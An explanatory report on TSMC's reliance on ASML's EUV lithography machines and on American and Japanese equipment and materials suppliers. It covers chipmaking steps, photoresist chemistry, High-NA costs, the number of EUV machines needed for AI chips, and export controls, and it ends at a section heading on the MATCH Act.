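# TSMC's dependence on ASML's EUV machines and other foreign suppliers

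## How is an advanced chip made, and what does TSMC buy from American and Japanese suppliers?

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It started in Hsinchu, Taiwan, in 1987 and now makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including those of Nvidia and AMD. It took 72.5% of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26 as SMIC Narrows Market* (2026). Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC of China third with 5.4%. TSMC's share for all of 2025 was 69.9%, up from 64.4% in 2024, according to TrendForce figures cited in ANI's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026). These percentages cover both old and new kinds of chip, and TSMC's share is higher at the leading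 edge, the newest process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology) in volume production.

TSMC buys the machines in its factories, or fabs, and most of its materials from other companies. The best-known supplier is ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. But printing is one step in a long cycle, and American and Japanese firms supply most of the equipment for the other steps.

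### One layer, step by step

A chip is a stack of patterned layers built on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. The transistors sit at the bottom, with a dozen or more levels of copper wiring above them. In its fiscal 2025 annual report, Lam Research, a Californian equipment maker, describes chipmaking as a set of core processes that repeat, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

It begins with deposition, in which gases react in a plasma inside a vacuum chamber and leave a thin film of insulator on the wafer. When the thickness has to be nearly exact, chipmakers use atomic layer deposition, a slower method that adds only a few layers of atoms at a time. Applied Materials, another Californian firm, leads in deposition. Lam is a clear second and leads in etching, according to Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp*, a short company profile. Lam also competes with ASM International of the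 Netherlands and Wonik IPS of South Korea in some types of film.

The wafer then moves to a machine called a track, which drips photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, onto the spinning wafer. The liquid spreads into a film some tens of nanometres thick, and the track bakes it. Tokyo Electron of Japan says it supplies about 90% of all tracks and practically all of those that work in line with EUV machines. Screen, also Japanese, is the main alternative for older lines.

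The wafer moves from the track into ASML's machine, where EUV light bounces off a patterned mask and onto the resist. The wafer then returns to the track, where it is baked again, and an alkaline developer removes the resist wherever the light struck it. The pattern now exists only in the resist. If the lines are too wide or misaligned with the layer below, TSMC can strip the resist and print again, but it can't do so after etching.

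In the etcher, reactive ions from a plasma cut trenches into the insulator through the gaps in the resist. Lam names Applied Materials, Hitachi and Tokyo Electron as its primary competitors in etching. Etching leaves residue, and a single particle in the wrong place can ruin a chip, so chipmakers clean the wafer repeatedly between steps. Lam's main rivals in wet cleaning are Screen, Tokyo Electron and Semes of South Korea. To form a wiring level, chipmakers then deposit a thin barrier film, fill the trenches with electroplated copper and polish off the surplus. Lam sells plating machines. Applied Materials sells most of the polishers, and Ebara of Japan is the usual second choice.

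Chipmakers inspect wafers throughout the cycle. One kind of machine compares each chip on the wafer with its neighbours, since a difference between chips that should be identical probably means a defect. Others measure film thickness, line width or the alignment between layers. KLA, a third Californian firm, holds a majority of this market according to Morningstar's *KLA Corp*. It competes with Applied Materials, which sells both optical and electron-beam inspection machines, and with Hitachi, which is strong in the electron microscopes that measure line widths. In a small part of the market, the Japanese firm Lasertec makes the only commercial machines that inspect patterned EUV masks with EUV light.

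Then the wafer goes round again for the next level.

### Why a qualified tool is hard to swap

Most of these steps have at least two capable suppliers, but TSMC is more dependent on its current ones than that suggests, because switching could alter a step and lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a chip needs 500 steps and each one goes right 99.9% of the time. Only about 61% of the chips will work (0.999^500). If each step goes right 99.99% of the time, about 95% will. Real defects cluster, so actual yields don't follow this calculation exactly, but it shows why fab managers dread small changes.

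Engineers keep a manufacturing step consistent with a recipe of gas flows, pressure, temperature, plasma power and timing, tuned on one model of machine. A rival's etcher has a different chamber, so the same settings cut a trench of a slightly different shape, but the later cleaning and filling steps are tuned for the old shape. To switch etchers, engineers therefore have to develop new recipes, run many test wafers and wait a long time for yield data, and the new machine may still perform worse.

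Lam tells investors that once a chipmaker has qualified a tool, it generally keeps using it "for that specific production application and technology node", as long as the tool performs to specification. Lam has an interest in sounding hard to replace, but it also presents this as a risk, because it expects difficulty selling where a chipmaker has already chosen a competitor's tool. Since the practice applies to one application on one node, TSMC can in principle choose a different tool when it moves from its N2 node to the later A14. A second supplier has its best chance when TSMC makes that choice, years before volume production.

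Chipmakers also keep buying parts and service after they buy a machine. Plasma erodes the inside of a chamber, so parts wear out on a schedule, and someone has to fit and calibrate the new ones. Applied Materials' *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025 describes a network of trained field engineers near its customers' sites. The company's services segment brought in $6.4 billion of its $28.4 billion in revenue, and its $7.1 billion services backlog was about as large as its backlog for new chipmaking systems. At KLA, service made up 23% of revenue in the quarter to March 2026. Lam Research (2026) reported $2.11 billion of support-related revenue out of $5.84 billion for the same quarter, although that figure includes some older-type machines as well as spares and service.

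Others can do some of this work. Applied Materials competes for service contracts with independent firms and with customers who do their own maintenance, and Lam competes with third-party makers of spare parts. If an American toolmaker withdrew its people, TSMC's lines would probably keep running at first but lose yield and uptime over weeks or months, faster on the newest machines, where outsiders know least. The toolmakers also depend on their suppliers, and both Applied Materials and Lam disclose that they can get some of their own components from only one supplier.

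How much these firms depend on TSMC in return is harder to determine. Applied Materials does not name the two customers that made up 19% and 15% of its revenue in fiscal 2025. Lam names TSMC and Samsung among its most significant customers of the past three fiscal years. Sales by country give a rougher guide. Taiwan accounted for $6.9 billion, or 24%, of Applied Materials' revenue, up from 15% a year earlier. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts Taiwan's share of KLA's fiscal 2025 revenue at 26%. Sales to Taiwan differ from sales to TSMC because Micron also makes memory chips there, and machines for TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan count as sales to those places. Still, TSMC's expansion is the most likely reason Taiwan's share of Applied Materials' revenue rose nine points in one year, and losing that much business would hurt any toolmaker.

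### How an EUV photoresist works

Machines last for years. Photoresist is a consumable, and a fab that runs out of it can't print.

The standard type is the chemically amplified resist. It contains a polymer whose side groups stop it dissolving in the developer, a photoacid generator that releases acid, and a little base to neutralise stray acid. The acid generator absorbs the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, directly. EUV light activates it indirectly, through electrons. A photon's energy in electronvolts is about 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so a 13.5-nanometre EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, compared with 6.4 for a DUV photon. The EUV photon has enough energy to knock an electron out of almost any atom in the film. That electron knocks others loose as it slows down, and these slower electrons activate the acid generators.

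The amplification happens in the bake after exposure. Each acid molecule cuts a protective side group off the polymer, survives the reaction, and moves on to the next group, so one molecule can make dozens of cuts or more. The developer then washes away the polymer wherever enough groups are gone. The resist therefore needs little light, which matters a great deal because EUV light is so expensive to produce. The drawback is that the acid drifts a few nanometres during the bake, which blurs the pattern.

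Random variation in the number of photons also causes defects. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, roughly 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre. A round hole 15 nanometres wide receives about 3,600 of them, and if the film absorbs a fifth, that leaves about 700. Random arrivals vary by about the square root of their number, here 26, or nearly 4%. That variation is harmless for a single hole, but a chip has billions of holes, and a few will absorb so many fewer photons than average that they never open. DUV light delivers about 14 times as many photons for the same energy, which makes such defects much less of a problem.

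Metal-oxide resists address both problems. They are made of tiny clusters of tin and oxygen with organic groups attached. Tin absorbs EUV several times as strongly as the carbon-based polymers do, so the resist captures more of the photons. The light breaks off the organic groups, and the bare clusters then link into a solid network that the developer can't dissolve. The developer therefore washes away only the unexposed part, the reverse of the usual chemically amplified process. The pattern blurs less because no acid has to travel, and the film can be thinner because it withstands etching well. However, tin can contaminate other equipment, the film is sensitive to moisture and waiting times, and a fab has to qualify a new process for it.

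### Who makes the resists and other materials

By most industry estimates, Japanese firms hold around nine-tenths of the world photoresist market and nearly all of the market for EUV resists. The two big specialists are Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, which generally ranks first or close to it, and JSR. JSR bought Inpria, the American pioneer of metal-oxide resists, in 2021, and a fund backed by the Japanese government took JSR private in 2024. Shin-Etsu Chemical also makes resists, but its silicon wafer business is much larger. Fujifilm, which started in photographic film, sells resists as well as developers, cleaning chemicals and polishing slurries.

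There are few suppliers outside this group. Dongjin Semichem of South Korea has sold EUV resist to Samsung, and DuPont's former electronics business, now the separate company Qnity, makes resists in the United States. The more interesting challenger may be Lam, which has developed a metal-containing resist that a machine deposits from vapour, with no liquid and no track. If chipmakers adopted it widely, some of TSMC's dependence would move from Japan to California rather than disappear. In 2025 Lam and JSR agreed to license each other's patents and work together.

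Other materials come from a wider range of suppliers. Shin-Etsu and Sumco, both Japanese, make around half of the world's silicon wafers, but GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea are also large producers. European and American companies such as Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products lead in bulk gases, which they often make in plants beside the fab. Japanese firms are also strong in the very pure acids and specialty gases used for etching and cleaning.

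### What TSMC discloses about its purchasing

TSMC's annual report for 2025 divides the company's main materials into five groups and lists five suppliers in each, identified by letters instead of names. It describes supply and demand as balanced in all five markets. TSMC says it buys raw wafers from multiple sources. Most of its chemical suppliers have put new operations near its fabs, and makers of polishing materials have done so or plan to. Most of its gas suppliers have plants in several regions. For lithographic materials, the group that should include photoresist, TSMC mentions working closely with suppliers on development, quality and delivery, but not multiple sourcing or nearby plants. The omission may mean little, since the report lists five suppliers for this group too, but it is consistent with outside evidence about the market.

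Three unnamed suppliers accounted for 26%, 19% and 10% of TSMC's net procurement of NT$105.9 billion in 2025. A year earlier, the same three accounted for 19%, 21% and 7% of NT$95.6 billion, so their combined share rose from 47% to 55%. TSMC attributes the changes mainly to shifts in customer demand. The 2025 total, about $3.4 billion, is less than 3% of TSMC's revenue. It is too small to include equipment, since Applied Materials alone sold twice that amount in Taiwan in its fiscal 2025. The percentages therefore don't rank all of TSMC's suppliers or measure its dependence on ASML or the American toolmakers.

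TSMC acknowledges its dependence most plainly in its discussion of risk, where it says it buys some raw materials from "sole-sourced suppliers" and warns that back-up supplies may not be readily available. It gets equipment and related services from "a limited number of suppliers", with a risk of long delivery times and of delayed or refused export licences. TSMC does not identify the materials or estimate what losing them would cost. Companies write such passages partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, but their lawyers would have little reason to invent a fact as specific as a sole source.

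### Two tests from 2019

In January 2019 TSMC noticed falling yields on its 16- and 12-nanometre lines at Fab 14B in Tainan. It traced the problem to a batch of photoresist containing a foreign polymer, which had formed because the supplier treated one component abnormally. TSMC scrapped the affected wafers. In February it estimated that the incident would reduce first-quarter revenue by about $550 million and gross margin by 2.6 percentage points, and it expected to make up most of the lost wafers in the second quarter. It also promised tighter checks on incoming materials and more inspection during production.

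These were DUV lines on a mature node, several generations behind what TSMC was then developing. One bad batch of resist caused the damage, even though the supply never stopped. A bigger stockpile would not have helped if it held the same batch, and a second supplier would have helped only if part of the line was already running on its product. Early detection, which depends on KLA's machines, limits this kind of damage. TSMC still recovered within months and kept its customers.

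The other case was a deliberate restriction. On 4 July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea over wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a separate licence for each export to South Korea of three materials: certain photoresists, including those for EUV; hydrogen fluoride for etching and cleaning; and fluorinated polyimide for displays. Japan cited security concerns. Approval could take about 90 days. According to South Korean trade data, Japan supplied about 92% of the country's photoresist imports, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide imports and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride imports in the first five months of that year.

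Samsung and SK Hynix, the country's two big chipmakers, did not halt production. They ran down stocks and looked for more, and Japan approved a first shipment of EUV resist in August. It eased the rule for resists that December and lifted the special controls on all three materials in March 2023. The episode therefore didn't test a full embargo, but it gives some evidence of how fast a large chipmaker can find substitutes, which varied by material. South Korean firms such as Soulbrain expanded their output of hydrogen fluoride, and imports of it from Japan fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2020. Most imported photoresist still came from Japan. Some EUV resist came from Belgium instead, but JSR has a joint venture there, so the switch diversified where the resist was made more than who supplied it.

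In a supply disruption, TSMC would probably also find some materials much harder to secure than others. It monitors inventories, looks for new sources and encourages suppliers to spread out their plants, which should protect much of its supply of wafers, gases and common acids. Resist is harder to stockpile because it keeps for months, not years, and harder to replace because TSMC must qualify each new formula layer by layer. Shin-Etsu makes resists in Yunlin and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo has a plant in Miaoli, both in western Taiwan, which helps with earthquakes in Japan and slow shipping. But the special polymers and acid generators in EUV resist still come largely from Japan, and Japanese export licensing could stop them as easily as the finished resist.

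## Why can TSMC not do without ASML's EUV machines?

Given time, TSMC could buy most of its tools from a second supplier. It has no such option for the machines that print the finest layers, because only ASML makes them. Those layers need EUV light because of a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, presents as the technical basis of resolution:

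smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers nearly everything else that engineers can adjust, such as the illumination angle and the mask design. For a pattern of repeating lines printed in one exposure, k1 can't fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is a realistic value.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest feature at k1 = 0.3 |
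|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Low-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

Feature size here means the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives slightly larger sizes, 13 nanometres for Low-NA EUV and 8 for High-NA, which correspond to a k1 of about 0.32. The tightest wires on TSMC's "3-nanometre" chips repeat at intervals of a little over 20 nanometres, so each wire is 11 or 12 nanometres wide. This width is about the limit for Low-NA EUV and about a quarter of the narrowest width immersion DUV can print. Nothing on these chips is 3 nanometres wide in this sense.

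### What multipatterning can recover

Chipmakers can get below 43 nanometres with immersion DUV by building one layer in several passes. One way is to split the pattern between two masks and print the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Any misalignment between the two exposures makes some gaps too wide and others too narrow.

Another method avoids that problem. The chipmaker prints a line, coats its sides with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two thin walls in its place. Doing this once reduces 43 nanometres to about 21, and doing it twice gives about 11, which in theory matches Low-NA EUV. But the walls form long parallel loops. To turn them into a circuit, the chipmaker has to cut them using further masks, and each cut has to be within a few nanometres of its target.

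In the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says a 3-nanometre wafer has about 70 lithography layers, of which 20 use EUV. If each of those 20 layers took three or four immersion exposures instead, they would need 60 to 80 exposures in total. Suppose this added 15 steps per layer, or 300 in all. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the extra steps alone would ruin about a quarter of the chips. At 99.99%, they would ruin 3%. Either way, the factory would need many more scanners and etchers to produce the same number of wafers.

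ASML says that a single EUV exposure requires fewer masks and steps and improves yield. ASML sells the machines and has an interest in saying this, but TSMC's choices support the claim. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without EUV, introduced EUV on a few layers the next year, and used it on many more at 5 nanometres. SMIC, which can't buy EUV machines, still relies on immersion multipatterning for its best chips.

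TSMC could in principle make AI chips on its old 7-nanometre lines if it ran short of EUV capacity. Patel thinks this might happen if computing power becomes scarce enough, but argues that the loss in performance would be greater than the difference in raw speed. Large AI models run across hundreds of chips. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more inside a chip, but at only around one terabyte per second between chips. With bigger transistors, the same model has to be spread over more chips, so more of the data has to move between chips at the slower speed.

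### How the machine makes and directs its light

No lamp or ordinary laser gives enough light at 13.5 nanometres, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator shoots about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second across a vacuum chamber. A laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light. The newest sources hit each droplet with three pulses, according to Patel. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on.

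Air absorbs EUV, so the whole light path has to be in a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors are coated with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nanometres thick, half the wavelength, so that the weak reflections from all the layers reinforce one another. Even a very good mirror of this type reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections. ASML therefore works hard to increase the power of the light source. In 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, about double the current level.

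The mask is also a mirror, and light reflects off its pattern into the projection optics, which shrink the image to a quarter of its size. The mask and the wafer move in opposite directions while a strip of light sweeps over a field of 26 by 33 millimetres, and then the wafer shifts to the next field. Patel puts the acceleration of these moving parts at around nine times gravity. Successive layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres, so the individual parts must hold their positions to within about 1 nanometre. ASML's current Low-NA model, the NXE:3800E, is specified to process 220 wafers per hour.

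### ASML's head start and its own suppliers

Nikon and Canon, both Japanese, still compete with ASML in DUV. Both also worked on EUV, and Nikon built test machines in the 2000s, but neither brought one to market, which left ASML with a monopoly. ASML shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, and its customers began volume production only in 2019. To help with the cost of developing EUV, ASML's biggest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, together bought 23% of the company in 2012 and agreed to fund its research. TSMC paid €838 million for a 5% stake, which it has since sold, and committed another €276 million for research.

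A new competitor would also need to match ASML's suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, in which ASML owns a 24.9% stake, makes the mirrors for every EUV machine. Trumpf, another German firm, makes the carbon dioxide laser that hits the tin. Cymer in San Diego builds the light source, and ASML bought the company in 2013 to speed up that work. In Connecticut, ASML makes the stage that carries the mask. ASML's roughly 5,100 suppliers make most of the machine's parts, and ASML lists its heavy dependence on a few single-source suppliers as a risk in its annual report. ASML also needs magnets containing rare earths, and it began preparing for Chinese export restrictions on them in early 2024.

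ASML cannot replace Zeiss, just as TSMC cannot replace ASML. Zeiss's optics also limit how fast ASML can grow. Patel counts 18 mirrors in each machine, so 60 machines a year need more than a thousand, and a tiny flaw in shape or coating ruins a mirror. He guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand highly specialised people on this work. ASML then assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes months.

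TSMC still depends on ASML after delivery, because a chipmaker that wants more from the machines it owns has to go back to ASML. In 2025, ASML upgraded NXE:3800E machines already in customers' fabs to the full 220 wafers per hour. Service and upgrades brought it €8.2 billion that year, a quarter of its sales.

### Why TSMC waited for High-NA

High-NA machines can print in one exposure what may take two or three with Low-NA, but TSMC has put off using them in production. In April 2026 it presented two new nodes, N2U for 2028 and A13 for 2029, that both use its existing type of EUV machine. According to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026), a High-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a Low-NA one. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, described getting more out of existing machines as a strength of the company's research.

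The cost comparison supported TSMC's position. ASML's EXE:5200B, its High-NA model for volume production, processes 175 wafers per hour. It costs twice as much as a Low-NA machine and runs at four-fifths of the speed, so one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much in machine time as one Low-NA exposure. Two Low-NA exposures are therefore cheaper than one High-NA exposure, but three are more expensive. The true break-even point is lower, since every additional exposure also needs its own mask, deposition and etching. High-NA becomes the cheaper choice as features shrink and more layers have to be split across several exposures.

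Intel has already started making chips with ASML's most advanced machines, according to a statement from ASML that Yang relays in *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对*, a Chinese-language news report from July 2026. In a joint announcement with ASML that September, TSMC (2026) said it intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 and expects to use it for more layers as transistors become more complex. This fits the April plan, whose last node arrives in 2029. Tom's Hardware suggests that the first High-NA node will be A10 or A11.

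The same announcement dealt with a drawback of High-NA machines, which can print only half as much area at once as Low-NA machines. Their wider aperture widens the cone of light at the mask, and because the mask is a mirror, the incoming and outgoing cones would overlap. The designers avoided this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction and fourfold in the other, which keeps the cones at the mask narrow enough to separate. The usable area of today's 6-inch mask is 104 by 132 millimetres, which a Low-NA machine shrinks to 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) on the wafer and a High-NA machine to 26 by 16.5 millimetres (429 square millimetres).

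The largest AI processors nearly fill the 858 mm² exposure field of a standard EUV machine. To print one with High-NA, TSMC would have to expose its two halves from separate masks and join the lines that cross the middle, a process called stitching. The halves have to align almost perfectly, designers have to keep delicate circuits away from the seam, and the machine loses time because it makes twice as many exposures per wafer.

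The proposed 12-inch mask, which measures 6 by 12 inches according to Tom's Hardware, is twice as long in the direction that the machine shrinks eightfold. This restores the full field of 26 by 33 millimetres and removes the seam. Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* that TSMC's two main rivals at the leading edge also back the change. ASML and TSMC aim for a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for production by 2033. The dates are distant because other companies have to redesign the mask blanks and the machines that write and inspect masks.

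From 2030 to 2033, then, TSMC would have to use High-NA with the small masks. It could stitch exposures together, keep difficult layers on Low-NA, or divide processors into smaller chips and connect them in one package. It is already good at connecting chips in a package. Techzine reports that TSMC plans to combine ten large chips in a package by 2028, compared with two in Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

### How many EUV machines do AI chips need?

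ASML recorded the sale of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 the year before, according to *Financial performance*, part of its annual report. Four of the 48 were High-NA. Together they brought in €11.6 billion, or about €240 million each. Output has risen quickly since. In the first quarter of 2026, ASML sold €6.3 billion worth of machines, and EUV made up two-thirds of that, according to heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026). At €240 million each, that is about 17 EUV machines in three months, a rate of about 70 a year.

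Patel also puts current output at about 70 machines a year, and he estimates how many are needed for each gigawatt of AI computing power, measured by the electricity that the data centres draw. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nanometres, 6,000 at 5 nanometres and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 EUV exposures per wafer, the 3-nanometre wafers need 1.1 million exposures, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can make about 590,000 exposures a year, so one gigawatt requires about 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to three and a half.

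On that basis, 70 machines support about 20 gigawatts of new AI chips each year. The estimate covers memory makers such as SK Hynix as well as TSMC. If a 5-nanometre wafer takes around 14 EUV exposures, TSMC needs about 1.2 million of the 2 million exposures, or two machines per gigawatt, and the memory makers need the other one and a half machines.

Patel's weakest assumption is probably the speed of 75 wafers an hour, since the specification for the NXE:3800E is 220. That specification applies to an exposure dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and demanding layers often need much more, which slows the machine. Older machines are slower too. Even so, 75 looks low for new machines, and Patel says he leaves out speed improvements for simplicity. He also notes that phones and computers will take some of the capacity. The table shows how many gigawatts a year 70 machines would support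 under different assumptions, with his other figures unchanged.

| Wafers per hour | All machines serve AI | Half serve AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 21 | 10 |
| 150 | 41 | 21 |
| 220 | 61 | 30 |

The two doubts change the estimate in opposite directions. At 150 wafers an hour with half the machines serving AI, the result is again about 20 gigawatts. The share that serves AI today may be below half. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines already in use, which at his rate could supply 70 to 85 gigawatts a year. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2026. Other countries are building data centres too, but this still leaves a lot of EUV capacity making other things. AI companies could outbid phone makers for some of that capacity before the number of machines limited them.

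Patel expected ASML to make 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, but ASML now plans to expand faster. In July 2026 it said that it would raise output of its most important machines by about 30% in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*). Starting from 70, that would mean about 91 machines in 2027 and 118 in 2028. In October ASML said that planned capacity would still fall short of demand in both years and that it was looking into a further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some chipmakers are already trying to order machines for 2029 and 2030 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*).

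### Who has the stronger hand?

TSMC matters a great deal to ASML. An unnamed customer, almost certainly TSMC, accounted for €7.8 billion, or 23.9%, of ASML's sales in 2025, up from 16.6% in 2024. Taiwan's share of sales rose from 15.4% to 25.5% over the same period, while South Korea's reached 25.0% and China's fell from 36.1% to 29.1%.

Demand for ASML's machines exceeds its capacity, so it could sell any machine that TSMC turned down to someone else. Memory makers provided most of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026, heise online reports, and South Korea was its largest market. In a slack market, a customer of TSMC's size could demand discounts.

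TSMC's best source of bargaining power with ASML has been its ability to manage without the newest model, the High-NA machine. But its substitute is more Low-NA machines, which ASML also sells. In July 2026 The Information reported that ASML planned to raise prices and that TSMC objected. According to Yang, ASML's finance chief Roger Dassen said on that month's earnings call that productivity gains left considerable room for higher Low-NA prices, though long delivery times would delay the effect. ASML had until then tied prices to how many wafers a machine could process. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) reports that it now wants to charge for other advantages as well. Only four months earlier, Patel had called ASML perhaps one of the most generous companies in the world, because it had never raised prices by more than it improved its machines.

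TSMC can afford a price rise. If it is the unnamed customer, a 10% rise on everything it bought from ASML in 2025 would have cost about €780 million, less than 1% of its revenue of around $120 billion. The rise would also add little to its customers' costs. Patel estimates that the EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost $1.2 billion (nearer $1 billion at ASML's average price), while the gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion. ASML's gross margin rose from 52.8% for 2025 to 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, already within the 56% to 60% range it had been aiming for in 2030. Given how long orders take, little of that increase can have come from the July price plan.

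ASML has a reason to maintain good relations with TSMC. High-NA machines have few buyers so far, and TSMC's commitment for 2030 would make it the largest. The 12-inch mask depends on TSMC even more, because the companies that make mask blanks and mask-writing machines would have little reason to retool without the prospect of TSMC's orders.

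## How do governments use TSMC's suppliers as leverage?

The United States uses TSMC's need for American machines to decide which customers TSMC may serve. It also blocks sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese firms that might otherwise rival TSMC, and it presses the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. China has responded with export controls on rare earths, which the machines' makers need.

### Deciding whom TSMC may serve

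American export law mostly covers goods that leave the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends it to certain goods made abroad. Under this rule, a foreign product can need an American licence because its maker used American technology, even if the product contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

The best-known case is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which barred American firms from supplying it without a licence. TSMC kept making chips for Huawei, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed in China. The American rules didn't apply to these chips because TSMC made them in Taiwan and their American content was below the threshold of 25% of their value. Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue that year.

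In May 2020 the US Commerce Department began restricting chips based on the machines used to make them, not just what the chips contained. The new rule covered chips that Huawei had designed if they came from a fab using machines that were direct products of American technology, such as Lam's etchers or KLA's inspection machines. TSMC used such machines, so it needed a licence to ship those chips to Huawei. It stopped taking Huawei's orders and had 120 days to deliver wafers already in production. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other firms, so in August the department extended the rule to any chip made with such machines if Huawei was involved in the sale.

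The rule works because no advanced fab runs without American machines. The United States can't inspect TSMC's lines in Taiwan at will, but it can fine the company or cut off its machines, spare parts and field engineers. Obeying also cost TSMC little. Other customers took the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue grew by a quarter in 2020. TSMC would find it much harder to obey an order to drop Apple or Nvidia.

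Huawei still got TSMC's chips. A teardown cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, found TSMC-made processor dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025. Huawei appears to have obtained such dies through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered from TSMC as an ordinary customer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in October 2024. In January 2025, the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer had ordered it or a trusted packaging firm had confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

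The United States also controls access to some of the equipment used in TSMC's own fab in Nanjing, China. The fab makes chips at 16 nanometres and older nodes, and accounted for about 2.4% of TSMC's 2024 revenue, according to heise's *Fab in China*. It had "validated end-user" status, a standing authorisation to receive controlled American equipment. Fortune (2025) reported in September that American officials had told TSMC they would end this status, as they had for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants.

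The status expired on 31 December 2025. The Commerce Department replaced it with an annual licence for TSMC, which spares each supplier from applying separately, according to a company statement quoted in *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China* (Jin and Lee, 2025). Samsung and SK Hynix received similar licences (Deccan Chronicle, *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China*). Production continued, but TSMC now has to apply again every year. The sums at stake in Nanjing are small for TSMC, so the licence gives Washington modest leverage over the company as a whole.

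### Could ASML switch off TSMC's machines?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan if China invaded. According to the report, American officials had raised the danger with the Dutch government, ASML had assured Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down, and the Dutch had run simulations of an invasion. ASML and TSMC declined to comment. How the shutdown would work, who could order it, and whether it would still work if Taiwan's internet cables were cut are not public.

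Whether TSMC's EUV machines can be shut down remotely may not matter much. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader could not operate TSMC's fabs because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Without ASML's support, a captured fab's EUV machines would gradually stop working even without a remote shutdown. A shutdown would mainly deny an invader the first weeks or months of production. The reported capability covers only EUV, so many of TSMC's older lines could run for longer.

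### Keeping the machines from China

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). SMIC had ordered one, but the Dutch government let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019. ASML told Reuters it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

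In October 2022 the United States imposed export controls that covered far more than EUV machines. It required licences for many American tools, and for almost any American item going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. It also barred American citizens and residents from helping such fabs without a licence, and within days American toolmakers withdrew engineers from Chinese customers.

Chinese chipmakers could still buy from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Japan closed part of this gap in July 2023, when it began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands followed in September with licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines. That October the United States claimed authority over two older immersion models, and a year later the Dutch took over licensing them. When the United States widened the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment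 in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls.

These steps took years, and Chinese firms used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 36% in 2024. Nearly all of the growth came from DUV machines that ASML could still legally ship.

### What the MATCH Act would change

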